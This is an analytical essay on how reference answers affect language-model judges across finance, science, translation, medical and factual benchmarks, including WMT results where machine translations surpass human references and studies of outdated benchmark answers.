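With four options and a judge that is right 60 per cent of the time, the judge accepts 60 per cent of correct answers and 13 per cent of wrong ones, for an AUC of 0.73. If it is right only 25 per cent of the time, the same as guessing, the AUC is 0.5 and it can't tell correct answers from wrong ones. For free-form answers, k (the number of possible answers) is very large, and the AUC becomes (1 + c)/2, where c is the judge's accuracy. Chen and colleagues treat these values as upper limits, because a judge and a candidate model that learned from similar data will often make the same mistake, and the judge will then accept the wrong answer.

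They tested this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as the judge. On research mathematics questions with five options, Sonnet answered 26.7 per cent correctly, not far above the 20 per cent expected from guessing, and its AUC was 0.49. On factual questions, it answered 56.7 per cent correctly and its AUC was 0.74, just under the limit of 0.78. Four judges from other developers also did much better on the factual questions than on the mathematics.

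One result exceeded the formula's limit of 0.69. Claude Haiku, a smaller model, had an AUC of 0.79 on graduate-level science questions. The questions varied in difficulty, and a judge can get an AUC above 0.5 just by scoring answers to easy questions higher. Haiku may also have solved more problems when it could read a candidate's reasoning than when it worked alone. If so, a judge's own exam score can understate how well it grades.

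The formula also underestimates a judge when checking an answer is easier than producing one. A judge that couldn't have solved a problem itself can still tell that an answer is wrong from incorrect units or a false step in a proof. That may be why GPT-4o still had a kappa of 0.30 on questions it had got wrong.

Published scores are a poor guide to whether a judge knows enough. Sonnet scored 84 per cent on the science questions when Chen and colleagues excluded the cases where it ran out of space before answering, and 62.6 per cent when they counted those cases as failures.

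### Graders who had read the reference

The finance study's main weakness is that its human graders also saw the references. Their instructions were to note any error they found in a reference but to "always enter the grade as if the reference is correct".

This could hide some errors, and it could also produce the same jump in kappa as the study's main result. Suppose a reference is wrong and GPT-4o's own answer is right. The graders mark GPT-4o's answer as incorrect, so the question goes into the group that GPT-4o "could not answer". GPT-4o then disagrees with the graders when it judges other answers without a reference, but agrees with them when it is given the faulty reference, which raises kappa.

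GPT-4o missed 51 of the 160 finance questions. If 16 of the references were wrong and GPT-4o was right on all 16 of those questions, they would account for nearly a third of its misses. The analysts reviewed the references repeatedly, so the real number of wrong references is probably lower, but the kappas don't rule out 16.

A question printed in the paper shows how easily a doubtful reference can go unnoticed. The task is to find the loan-to-value ratio of a $183,160,000 slice of a $407 million loan, made against assets worth $550,750,000. For the second part, the reference divides the slice by the value of the assets and gives 33.24 per cent instead of the correct 33.26 per cent, a harmless slip because the graders could allow for rounding. The first part matters more, because the reference subtracts $20,350,000, the share of the loan that the lender's side must keep, from the value of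 the assets before dividing, and arrives at 34.53 per cent. The question mentions the retained share but doesn't say to subtract it. A candidate model that divides by the full value gets 33.26 per cent, and the instructions require the graders to mark it wrong. The subtraction may be standard practice among these analysts, but graders who have to trust the reference can't check whether it is.

The instructions may also partly explain why human references did slightly better than verified GPT-4o ones. The graders had to reject answers whose intermediate steps disagreed with the human reference, and a judge with that reference in its prompt could apply the same standard.

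Graders who judge correctness for themselves do find such problems. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), annotators checked whether 624 answers to open questions were factually correct. Grading against the references had produced 5 false acceptances and 66 false rejections, mostly because the references were incomplete.

### Newer judges

The models in the finance study are two years old, and newer ones can answer far more questions by themselves. References still help the newer models, and some newer experiments avoid the problem with the graders.

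*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 "decision models", which are cheap judges because they return a probability for each of a few fixed options instead of writing text. One test was JudgeBench, with 350 pairs of answers to questions from existing datasets. GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model, wrote one short reference per question, and nobody checked it. Unlike in the finance study, the reference and the standard of truth therefore came from different sources.

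Kev-4B, one of the smallest judges, picked the right answer in 66.6 per cent of pairs without a reference and 88 per cent with one. The second score is not significantly different from the 84.4 per cent GPT-5.6 scored as a judge without a reference and without being allowed to reason first. With a reference, Kev-4B assessed each answer separately, which could explain some of its gain. But when it assessed answers separately with a checklist and no reference, it scored only 68.3 per cent.

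Eleven of the 14 judges scored between 90.3 and 93.4 per cent with the references. GPT-5.6 scored 93.1 per cent when it could reason before judging. The small judges' scores seem to reflect GPT-5.6's ability, and presumably its mistakes too. Choosing the best of 16 answers to a question cost about half a cent with one GPT-5.6 reference and a small judge, compared with about 8 cents when GPT-5.6 reasoned about every answer. These results depend on the question having one right answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) and Subramanian both found that a reference can make judging worse when it is only one of many acceptable answers.

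Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, did without human graders altogether. Their 755 questions are about perovskite solar cells, and a program calculated the answers from 45,441 records of experimental devices. A typical question asks for the median performance of a group of cells. Few people or models could know that by heart, so the judge really does depend on the reference. Six systems built on the open model Qwen3-14B gave 4,530 answers, of which 20.4 per cent were correct. The judges worked with the calculated answer, with the passages or database results that the system had retrieved, or with neither:

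| Judge (kappa) | Calculated answer | Retrieved material | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.576 | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.673 | 0.226 | 0.087 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.621 | 0.248 | 0.112 |

The retrieved passages hardly helped Opus, one of Anthropic's stronger models, because a judge can't confirm a median taken over hundreds of papers from eight passages. Qwen3-14B with the reference answer did better than Opus without it, so a small judge with a good reference can beat a much larger judge that lacks one.

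The calculated answers are both the reference and the standard of truth, so an error in the records would not show up in the 0.982. Han and colleagues looked for such errors and found 13 suspicious records, at least seven of them from papers on cells for indoor light. Six of the 755 answers depended on these records, and leaving out those questions changed no kappa by more than 0.005.

Wrong references still mislead newer judges. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models marked physics answers after being given no reference solution, a correct one or a false one. The correlation between Claude's marks and the human marks was 0.885 with the correct solution and 0.719 with the false one. On answers that a human had given full marks, the false solution raised every model's error far above the usual disagreement between human markers.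 The models did no better on those answers with a correct solution than with none, as one would expect if they could already solve the problems.

### Generous judges

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, studied judges in three languages. They first tested each judge's knowledge of the task it was grading, then added the reference answer to the prompt, in different positions, and counted how many verdicts changed. Without a reference, the judges gave credit to too many incorrect answers. Adding one reversed up to 85 per cent of the verdicts in some settings. A reversed verdict isn't necessarily a better one, but when they compared a subset with human judgments, the changes were generally in the same direction as the human judgments.

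*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes a similar tendency in 12 judge models that rated answers to a sample of 5,000 prompts. The ratings bunched near the top of the scale, and the paper's explanation is that most answers look good when a judge sees them alone.

The solar-cell study fits this for weak judges but not for Opus. Without the calculated answers, Qwen3-14B accepted 45.7 per cent of the wrong answers. It gave the top rank to the system with no access to the literature, although only 4.2 per cent of that system's answers were correct. Qwen3-14B had written those answers itself, so it probably repeated the same errors when judging them. Opus accepted 11.1 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 30.7 per cent of correct ones. These roughly 400 false acceptances and 280 false rejections partly cancelled out, so it estimated the systems' overall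 accuracy at 23 per cent, close to the true 20.4.

Opus accepted 46.6 per cent of the wrong answers from the system that queried the database directly, compared with 6 to 11 per cent for the systems that searched text. It estimated the database system's accuracy at 66.4 per cent when it was really 52.6. Kranti and Vajjala recommend grading a sample with references before relying on a judge without them. Judging by Opus's results, that sample should include answers from every system in the comparison, because a judge can be strict with one and generous with another.

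## Open-ended tasks: references as examples of quality, and systems that surpass them

The finance and solar-cell questions each have one right answer, so a judge can check whether a candidate answer matches it. Many other requests to language models, such as writing a wedding toast or summarizing a report, have no single correct answer, and two good responses may share hardly a sentence. A judge that required answers to be equivalent to a reference would reject almost all of them.

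A reference can still help as an example. Suppose a user wants a short email that declines a job offer but keeps the employer friendly. The reference email declines in the second sentence, thanks the employer, gives one reason and ends after 80 words. A judge who has read it is more likely to notice that one answer never clearly declines and that another runs to five paragraphs. But the judge still has to work out which features of the reference matter, such as declining the offer, and which don't, such as exactly where the reason appears.

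### Telling the judge how to use the reference

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, by researchers from Yale, Meta and other institutions, measures how much such examples help. The test used pairs of responses from five datasets in which people had already picked the better response. The datasets cover ordinary instructions, deliberately tricky pairs, conversation, summarising and a broad mix of tasks. GPT-4o wrote the references, and 11 weaker open models judged the pairs. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the same response as the people, averaged over both orders of showing the two responses.

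| What the judge received | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No reference, basic prompt | 72.3 |
| No reference, the researchers' improved prompt | 73.7 |
| The judge's own answer, little guidance | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o's answer, little guidance | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o's answer, RefMatch prompt | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o's answer, RefEval prompt | 79.1 |

With the RefEval prompt, the judge decides which response follows the instruction better. The prompt describes the reference as effective and factually correct, and has the judge check facts against it, work out why it succeeds, and then consider how closely each response matches it. RefMatch goes further by having the judge pick whichever response is more similar to the reference in meaning and style.

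When the prompt gave little guidance, a GPT-4o reference helped the judge only 0.7 points more than the judge's own answer did. Explicit instructions on how to use the same reference added another 5 points. The paper reports a total gain of 6.8 points over the basic prompt. The 5.4-point gain over the researchers' own reference-free prompt is probably a fairer figure, because that prompt already includes some of the better wording.

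The gain was also uneven. On the tricky pairs, RefEval raised accuracy from 67.8 to 74.9 per cent. On MT-Bench conversations it reached 76.7 per cent, but one of the reference-free prompts reached 76.5. Weak judges benefited most. Mistral 7B rose from 61.2 to 69.6 per cent, while Llama 3.1 70B barely changed (85.6 to 85.9) and Qwen 2.5 14B got slightly worse. A reference is little help to a judge that is nearly as good as the reference writer. Stronger judges did improve on the tricky pairs when people had edited the references.

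### Training on the same examples

The researchers then used reference-guided judging to train two small models. DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger open model, wrote a reference for each of 60,000 instructions, for about $40 in total. In the first stage, the small models learned to imitate these references. In the second, each model wrote five responses to every instruction and judged them itself, using the reference to compare the responses in all ten possible pairs. Training then made its best response more likely and its worst response less likely.

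Two benchmarks measured the result as a win rate against GPT-4's answers. The scores for Llama 3 8B were:

| Stage | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0 | 27.1 |
| After imitating the references | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| After also judging itself without references | 67.5 | 53.8 |
| After also judging itself with references | 73.1 | 58.7 |

The references therefore helped twice, first as texts to copy and then as guides for the judge. When the researchers replaced the judge with ROUGE, a metric that counts shared words, the second stage reached only 56.4 and 52.1 per cent. Reference-guided judging helped most with coding and maths, where there is often a right answer. For the other small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, it made less difference on creative tasks.

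The small model's final AlpacaEval score was 44.4 per cent when it trained with references from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker reference writer. It had reached 49.2 per cent without references, when a separate scoring model chose between its responses. Most of the loss came from the imitation stage, after which the score was only 28.7 per cent. On Arena-Hard, though, the final score was 58.3, almost the same as with DeepSeek's references.

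DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the references, scores 84.8 and 94.9 per cent on the two benchmarks. Neither small model matched it, so the experiment can't show how such a judge affects a model that is at least as good as the writer of its references.

### Making the reference out of the candidate answer

Another weakness of fixed references in open-ended tasks is that even a good one may have little to do with the response being graded. In *RevisEval*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) first tested this on MT-Bench, using GPT-4's answers as references. They sorted the responses by similarity to the reference and found that reference-based grading agreed better with people as similarity increased, while grading without a reference did about equally well at every level.

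Their solution is to write a new reference for every candidate answer:

1. A language model, the reviser, receives the instruction, the candidate answer and the criterion for grading, such as coherence.
2. It rewrites the candidate answer to improve it on that criterion, keeping what is already good.
3. The judge grades the original answer with the rewritten one as its reference.

If a story about a lighthouse keeper has a muddled ending, the reference is the same story with a clearer ending, so the judge can see what was missing. A human-written story about a train robbery would help the judge much less. For pairwise grading, the reviser rewrites one of the two answers, chosen at random, and uses the other as guidance after being warned that it may contain faults.

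Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with human ratings by Kendall's tau. In its simplest form, this is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

so 1 means that two rankings are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated. With GPT-4 as both reviser and judge, the results were:

| Task | No reference | Human reference | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
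| Translation | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Text written from data | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Stories | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Human references improved the grading of translations but worsened the grading of stories, since a story's opening can be continued in almost any way while a source sentence has a limited range of translations. The harm was far greater for a Llama 3.1 8B judge that the researchers had trained for grading, whose agreement on stories fell from 0.26 to 0.09. Using revised answers as references avoided this harm, but the gains over having no reference were small except in translation, where a human reference worked equally well.

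The method also improved pairwise grading of general instructions. GPT-4 agreed with people in 74.9 per cent of pairs without a reference, 76.4 with its own fresh answer as the reference and 78.1 with a revised answer. The trained Llama judge shows where the limit lies:

| Reference for the Llama judge | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.9 |
| Fresh answer by Llama | 65.1 |
| Answer revised by Llama | 65.9 |
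| Fresh answer by GPT-4 | 68.8 |
| Answer revised by GPT-4 | 70.4 |

Creating the reference by revising the candidate answer, rather than writing a new one, added 0.8 points with Llama and 1.6 with GPT-4. Using GPT-4 instead of Llama as the reviser added 4.5 points. A reviser can only fix the faults it detects. If it misses a false claim, the claim stays in the reference and the candidate answer looks better than it is. If the candidate answer is already better than anything the reviser could write, the revision may make it worse.

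RevisEval also gives up a safeguard, because its reviser has to read the candidate answer. On maths questions, GPT-4 made fewer grading errors when it wrote its reference without seeing the candidate answers. The trade seems sensible for a story, which has no right answer, but risky for a calculation.

### Translation without a reference

Translation has many acceptable answers, but the source text fixes what they must mean. A judge that knows both languages can therefore check a translation without any reference. Translation systems have also caught up with the people who write the references.

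Germans say of a tedious meeting, "Die Sitzung zog sich wie Kaugummi", literally that it stretched like chewing gum. Suppose the human translator kept the image and wrote, as the reference, "The meeting dragged on like chewing gum." Two systems offer:

- "The meeting dragged on and on."
- "The meeting pulled itself like chewing gum."

"The meeting dragged on and on" is natural English and arguably better than the reference. An English speaker would not say "The meeting pulled itself like chewing gum", but that version shares five words with the reference and the natural one shares four, so a metric that counts shared words will score the worse translation higher. A judge that looks for similarity may do the same, because the worse translation keeps the image of chewing gum.

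The problem also occurs in practice. *In the Blind* (2026) describes a 2020 study by Freitag and colleagues, which found that scoring against standard human references rewards "translationese", text that still shows the structure of the source language, and that paraphrasing the references changed how metrics ranked systems.

Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, were among the first to use a language model as the judge. GPT-4 received each source passage and its translation, with or without a human reference, and gave a score. Averaging the scores for each system produced a ranking. Accuracy was the share of pairs of systems that GPT-4 put in the same order as professional human raters. The test covered 54 sets of translations, some of them human, in three language directions. They tried four prompts:

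| GPT-4's task | With reference (%) | Without reference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 100 | 89.8 | 87.6 |
| Score from 0 to 100, other wording | 88.7 | 89.1 |
| One to five stars | 91.2 | 89.1 |
| One of five quality labels | 89.1 | 91.2 |

Across all four prompts, the reference helped twice and hurt twice, and the averages were 89.7 per cent with it and 89.3 per cent without it. People usually quote the top row, where the reference helped by 2.2 points. In every row, GPT-4 without a reference beat the best existing metric, which used references and reached 85 per cent. BLEU, the classic metric based on shared word sequences, reached 70.8 per cent.

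So by early 2023 a good judge hardly needed the reference to compare whole systems, though it was less precise about individual passages. Without a reference, GPT-4 gave about 60 per cent of all passages a score of exactly 95. It still ranked the systems sensibly, because better systems earned that score more often.

### How much the quality of a reference matters

Metrics that depend on references generally work better when the references are good. Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, found that metrics agreed more closely with human ratings of individual passages when the references were better. Every metric they tried also improved when they used up to seven references per passage and took the average or highest score. In the gum example, a second reference without the image would have saved the better translation from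 a low score.

Studies disagree about how much the quality of references matters. According to *In the Blind*, Freitag and colleagues found in 2023 that poor references can badly damage metrics, but Mathur and colleagues had found in 2020 that reference quality made very little difference. One reason may be that some faults matter much more than others. *REBEAL* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately damaged references in seven ways and then re-ranked nine translation systems. Five kinds of damage hardly changed the order. When names and other entities were swapped, two metrics, chrF and BERTScore, reversed 8 of the 36 pairs of systems, giving a Kendall's tau of (28 − 8) / 36 = 0.56 between the old and new rankings. Two stronger metrics, trained on human ratings, reversed two or three pairs.

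*ACES* (2023), a collection of difficult test cases, suggests that reference-based metrics tend to ignore the source text, which could in principle help them detect a swapped name. Metrics are also less reliable for good translations. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024), the correlation between one of the best metrics and human ratings of English–German translations was 0.71 overall but 0.40 among high-quality translations. Some of that drop is a statistical effect, since any measure correlates less well when the things it measures differ less. Even so, the metrics are least informative about the systems people most want to compare.

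### When human translations stopped winning

At the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), teams translate the same new texts, and professional agencies translate them to provide the references. Human annotators then mark errors in each translation and score it without using a reference as the standard. The organisers group the results into clusters so that no system outside the winning cluster is statistically tied with one inside it.

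Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, reported that human references were in the winning cluster for 7 of 11 language pairs. A year later, the figure was 6 of 15, according to Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. In each of the other nine, at least one system ranked above the human translation. A few of the 2025 scores, out of 100, show the range:

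| Language pair | Human translation | Best system | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 1 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 1 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 3–4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 9–12 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 11–13 |

In English-to-Chinese translation, ten systems scored higher than the reference. A judge that rewarded similarity to the reference could lead all ten to produce worse translations.

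These results don't show that machines translate better than the best human translators. The agencies were professional but not necessarily as careful as a literary or sworn translator, and their quality varied. In 2024 the organisers had GPT-4 score the references on a scale where 0 is perfect and −1 means one minor error. The Hindi reference averaged −3.33. The agency insisted that it was flawless, but human annotators later placed it in the third cluster. The agency responsible for Russian improved its translations after seeing the scores, and they finished in the winning cluster. The check is useful but not sufficient, because GPT-4 missed that the Ukrainian reference was weaker.

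The scoring method may also favour machines. Annotators who look only for errors can give full marks to a translation that is correct but dull. For Serbian, a translation researcher went through 40 documents again and marked especially natural, idiomatic passages as well as errors. The human translation, sixth in the official results, came third of the nine translations when both were counted. It was comparable with the second-placed system but clearly behind the best one, Gemini 2.5 Pro. One annotator is weak evidence, but *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that machine translations had overtaken the human reference in accuracy, while the human translation was still clearly more fluent.

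References are still useful. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), a companion to the study in which human translations lost in nine language pairs, compared automatic graders with the human scores. Large language models were best at ranking whole systems, but the best graders for ranking translations of a single passage were three older metrics that only compare a translation with the reference. The organisers call this second result surprising and say it needs further analysis. They also tested programs that correct translations, and found that the corrections often improved a translation while moving it further from the human reference, so its similarity score would fall even though the translation was better.

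### Physicians who could no longer improve the answers

In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well models respond to 5,000 realistic health conversations. It grades responses with rubrics instead of reference answers. TechRound reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries took part and that their rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, or about ten for each conversation. A response can earn up to ten points on each criterion, or lose points if it does something harmful. GPT-4.1 applies the rubrics.

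OpenAI also had physicians write responses, some from scratch and some by rewriting responses from models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians improved on responses from September 2024 models, and that physicians working without a model's help scored lowest. When physicians rewrote responses from GPT-4.1 and o3, two models from April 2025, they no longer raised the HealthBench scores.

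The low scores of unaided physicians are weaker evidence than the rewriting experiment, because a checklist rewards covering many points and a busy physician may give sound advice in three sentences. In the rewriting experiment, physicians started with the model's full response and could keep everything in it, though they may still have cut material that they thought unnecessary but the checklist rewarded. The grader was also one of the two newer models, although The Decoder reports that its verdicts matched doctors' verdicts about as often as doctors' verdicts matched each other.

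If OpenAI had used the physicians' own responses as references, it would have compared the newer models' responses with lower-scoring ones. The checklists avoid this because a physician can list what a good response should include without having to write one. But they give no credit for a useful point that no physician thought to list.

### Asking about quality instead of similarity

A reference may remain useful after systems surpass it, as long as the judge is told to choose the better response rather than the one more similar to the reference. In the gum example, a judge could use the reference to confirm that the sentence is about a tedious meeting and still choose "dragged on and on". Similarly, Kocmi and Federmann's main prompt shows GPT-4 the reference but defines a score of 100 as perfect meaning and grammar.

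Most systems haven't passed the reference. For English to Czech in 2025, two systems ranked above the human translation and one was level with it, but 16 ranked below. The reference is still a good guide for telling those 16 apart. This may partly explain why simple reference-based metrics did so well on single passages that year.

Asking a judge about quality doesn't stop similarity to the reference from affecting its judgment, however. RefEval has the judge choose the better response, but also tells it to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. This instruction is a reasonable defence against padding, though it would also count against a medical response that mentions a dangerous drug interaction the reference missed. In the RevisEval experiments, using human-written stories as references made GPT-4 a worse judge of stories, even though its prompt included a quality criterion.

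There is little direct evidence on how a quality prompt performs once the candidates are better than the reference. In the alignment study, RefEval beat RefMatch by only 1.4 points, probably because GPT-4o's references were better than most of the responses. When the reference is better than the responses, the response closer to it is usually the better one. I expect the gap to grow as the responses improve, but the study didn't test this.

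A judge can reward an answer for improving on the reference only if it recognises the improvement, which takes roughly the knowledge it would need to grade without a reference. Weak judges gain the most from references, but they are also the least able to tell an improvement from a mistake.

Some developers have therefore stopped using references to compare the best translation systems. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, uses GPT-5.6 Sol to score meaning and fluency separately, without references, on the 2026 WMT texts. This fits the 2025 finding that language models are best at ranking whole systems, but not the finding about single passages. The 2025 WMT organisers combined reference-based and reference-free metrics in their automatic ranking, because poor references make the first kind less reliable and the second kind has other faults.

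One of those faults may be a preference for translations that stay close to the source. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) considers this as a possible reason why its reference-free judge favours machine translations that people have corrected over translations that people wrote from scratch. The judge may be penalising the human translators' freer choices, or the corrected translations may be more polished. Telling these explanations apart would require human ratings of the same texts.

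## Factual questions whose answers have changed since the test was written

A reference answer about the state of the world can become false, whereas a reference translation stays as good as when it was written, even if translation systems later surpass it. SelfAware, a test released in 2023, includes a question about the world's most populous country. The reference answer is China, but India overtook China that year, so a model that answers "India" is marked wrong.

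*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the correct answers had changed in five popular tests of factual knowledge: TriviaQA (2017), BoolQ and Natural Questions (both 2019), TruthfulQA (2022) and SelfAware. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions.

### Looking up the current answers

The study had three steps:

1. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, picked out the time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a factual answer that can change. It voted three times on each question. This left about 1,900 questions.
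2. On 18 and 19 July 2025, a program looked up the current answers. It tried Wikipedia first, and GPT-4o-mini extracted the answer from what it found. For the 78 per cent of questions that Wikipedia didn't settle, Qwen2.5-14B split the question into smaller ones, searched Google up to 15 times and put together an answer.
3. Eight models from 2023 and 2024 answered the questions, and a judge checked which of the answers stated the same fact.

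Let r be the reference, t the current answer, c the candidate answer and N the number of time-sensitive questions. The paper defines three measures:

- Dataset drift score = (questions where r ≠ t) / N. This is the share of references that no longer match the current answer.
- Evaluation misleading rate = (questions where c = t and c ≠ r) / N. This is how often a model gives the current answer and loses the point for it.
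- Temporal alignment gap = (questions where c = t) / N − (questions where c = r) / N. This is the model's score against current answers minus its score against the references.

Suppose someone wrote five references early in 2022 and a model answered the questions in July 2025:

| Question | Reference | Current answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most populous country | China | India | India |
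| UK prime minister | Boris Johnson | Keir Starmer | Keir Starmer |
| Number of NATO members | 30 | 32 | 30 |
| Tallest building | Burj Khalifa | Burj Khalifa | Burj Khalifa |
| Most men's football World Cups | Brazil | Brazil | Germany |

Three of the five references have changed, so the drift score is 60 per cent. The model loses a point for a current answer on two questions, so the misleading rate is 40 per cent. It matches the current answer on three questions (60 per cent) and the reference on two (40 per cent), so the gap is 20 points. The gap is smaller than the misleading rate because the model also gains a point for an outdated answer, that NATO has 30 members. In general, the gap is the misleading rate minus the share of questions on which an outdated answer earns a point.

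### What the study found

The table gives the paper's figures, with GPT-4o-mini's misleading rate as an example. The last column multiplies the first two.

| Test | Time-sensitive (% of all questions) | Drift score (% of time-sensitive) | Misleading rate (% of time-sensitive) | Outdated (% of all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2.2 | 37.1 | 19.9 | 0.8 |
| BoolQ | 13.8 | 63.8 | 17.1 | 8.8 |
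| Natural Questions | 10.2 | 24.2 | 24.1 | 2.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 19.6 | 36.9 | 23.1 | 7.2 |
| SelfAware | 11.2 | 28.3 | 22.1 | 3.2 |

Among time-sensitive questions, 24 to 64 per cent of references were outdated, and misleading rates were as high as 24 per cent. A peer reviewer calculated the shares of the whole test in the last column and pointed out that some are small. Jiang and colleagues replied that the bias arises only among time-sensitive questions, so a share of the whole test understates it. That is fair if the aim is to measure how current a model's knowledge is, but the last column is more useful for comparing overall scores. Replacing every time-sensitive reference with the current answer would raise GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy by about 0.2 points on TriviaQA and 3.1 on TruthfulQA.

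Both ends of the 24-to-64 range are probably errors in the paper. The drift scores for BoolQ and Natural Questions, 63.78 and 24.19, are identical to Qwen2.5-14B's scores against current answers on those tests. They also conflict with the other results. If only 24.19 per cent of the Natural Questions references had changed, GPT-4o-mini would have known the current answer to 99 per cent of the changed questions but only 17 per cent of the rest.

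The other results allow a better estimate for BoolQ. When a yes/no answer has changed, any "yes" or "no" matches either the reference or the current answer, but not both. The share of a model's answers that match exactly one of them should therefore be close to the drift score. That share is between 26 and 30 per cent for all eight models, which would make about 4 per cent of BoolQ outdated instead of 8.8 per cent. By the same reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's results imply a drift score of 35 per cent or more for Natural Questions, which would make about 4 per cent of that test outdated too.

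Even so, outdated references can change which model looks better. On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 70 per cent against the references and Ministral 8B scored 54.7. Against the current answers, Llama scored 57.6 and Ministral 59.6.

### Doubts about the current answers

Human reviewers checked 105 of the retrieved answers and accepted 89.5 per cent. The other 10.5 per cent could have made the drift score too high or too low. SelfAware, for example, has a drift score of 28 per cent. At that error rate, the true figure would be about 18 per cent if all the wrong retrievals were on questions whose references were still right, and about 39 per cent if they were all old answers that matched outdated references.

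Some of the answers may be out of date. The prompt that decided when to stop searching told Qwen to accept information even if it wasn't the most recent, which is odd for a study of outdated facts. The paper is also unclear about whether reviewers checked that an answer was true or only that it matched the evidence the program had found. If they checked only for a match, they would miss answers that came from an outdated web page.

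The drift score also counts every mismatch as ageing, whatever caused it. One BoolQ question is whether people have to pay to use the ITV Hub, a British streaming service, and the reference answer is yes. Jiang and colleagues cite this answer as outdated because viewers can now watch free with adverts. But the passage supplied with the question describes a separate paid version without adverts, which suggests that the ordinary service was already free and the reference was probably wrong from the start.

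When GPT-4o-mini received BoolQ's passages along with the questions, its temporal alignment gap fell from 4.4 points to −14.9. BoolQ is a reading test, so a model that answers from the passage is doing the task correctly, but the paper treats the drop as old text misleading the model.

The two models with the highest average misleading rates, GPT-4o-mini (21 per cent) and Qwen2.5-14B (17 per cent), were the two that helped find the current answers. If one of them made the same mistake in both roles, the study would count a wrong answer as an up-to-date one. Such mistakes probably explain little of GPT-4o-mini's rate, because it extracted the answers to only about a fifth of the questions. A simpler explanation is that both models were among the strongest of the eight and knew more recent facts.

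All eight models were small or inexpensive, and their training ended well before July 2025. A model that knew or could look up every current answer would have a misleading rate equal to the drift score, which is the maximum possible. The penalty for being up to date should therefore be larger for today's models than for the ones in the study.

### Putting a date in the question

One remedy is to include a date in the question, as Phan and colleagues required for questions about law. One test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes only questions whose answers don't change or that specify a date, such as who was US president in 1995.

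Adding a date can also keep an older question usable. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) told models to answer some older questions as of a given year, and told the judge not to overrule the references with newer facts. But a year can be too coarse. The UK had three prime ministers in 2022, so "as of 2022" doesn't identify one of them. Hu and colleagues' prompt resolves such cases by using the end of the year, which would make a reference answer of "Boris Johnson", written that spring, wrong.

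*Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to generate dated questions automatically from a database that stores when each fact started and stopped being true, such as the dates of each president's term. A program writes a database query with a time condition, GPT-4o turns the query into a question, and the database supplies the answer. When someone adds a new president to the database, the questions and answers update automatically. GPT-4o translated 91.5 per cent of the queries correctly, so about one question in twelve would be faulty without further checks.

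*ViAdminShift* (2026), a test about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, stores both the old and new answers so that graders can tell an outdated answer from one that was never right. It also includes places that the reform left unchanged, as a control.

### Updating the answers

A test of current knowledge needs references that are kept up to date. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a test of 600 questions in four equal groups. The answers in one group almost never change, those in another change over several years, and those in a third change within about a year. The fourth group has questions with false premises, such as one that asks in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he wasn't allowed to play. Each question has a date for its next review, and the test leaves out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once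 a week.

On the project's page, FreshLLMs, the maintainers promise an update every week or on request. A later copy at ecosyste.ms lists 54 versions in the 62 weeks to 6 May 2025, with one gap of almost seven weeks. Keeping the test's 600 questions current therefore takes a lot of work. Kim and colleagues report that RealTimeQA, a test based on weekly news, stopped updating because manual curation cost too much. Updates to *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) are planned only once a year, partly because of the cost. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) sorts questions by how often their answers are likely to change and whether that rate is stable, which could help maintainers decide what to check first.

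Automatic updating is much cheaper. Jiang and colleagues spent $49.53 looking up current answers to 798 questions from Natural Questions, or about 6 cents each. But at an error rate of 10.5 per cent, about 84 of the new references would be wrong, and some would replace references that were still right. The researchers intend their method to measure how outdated a test is, not to update it.

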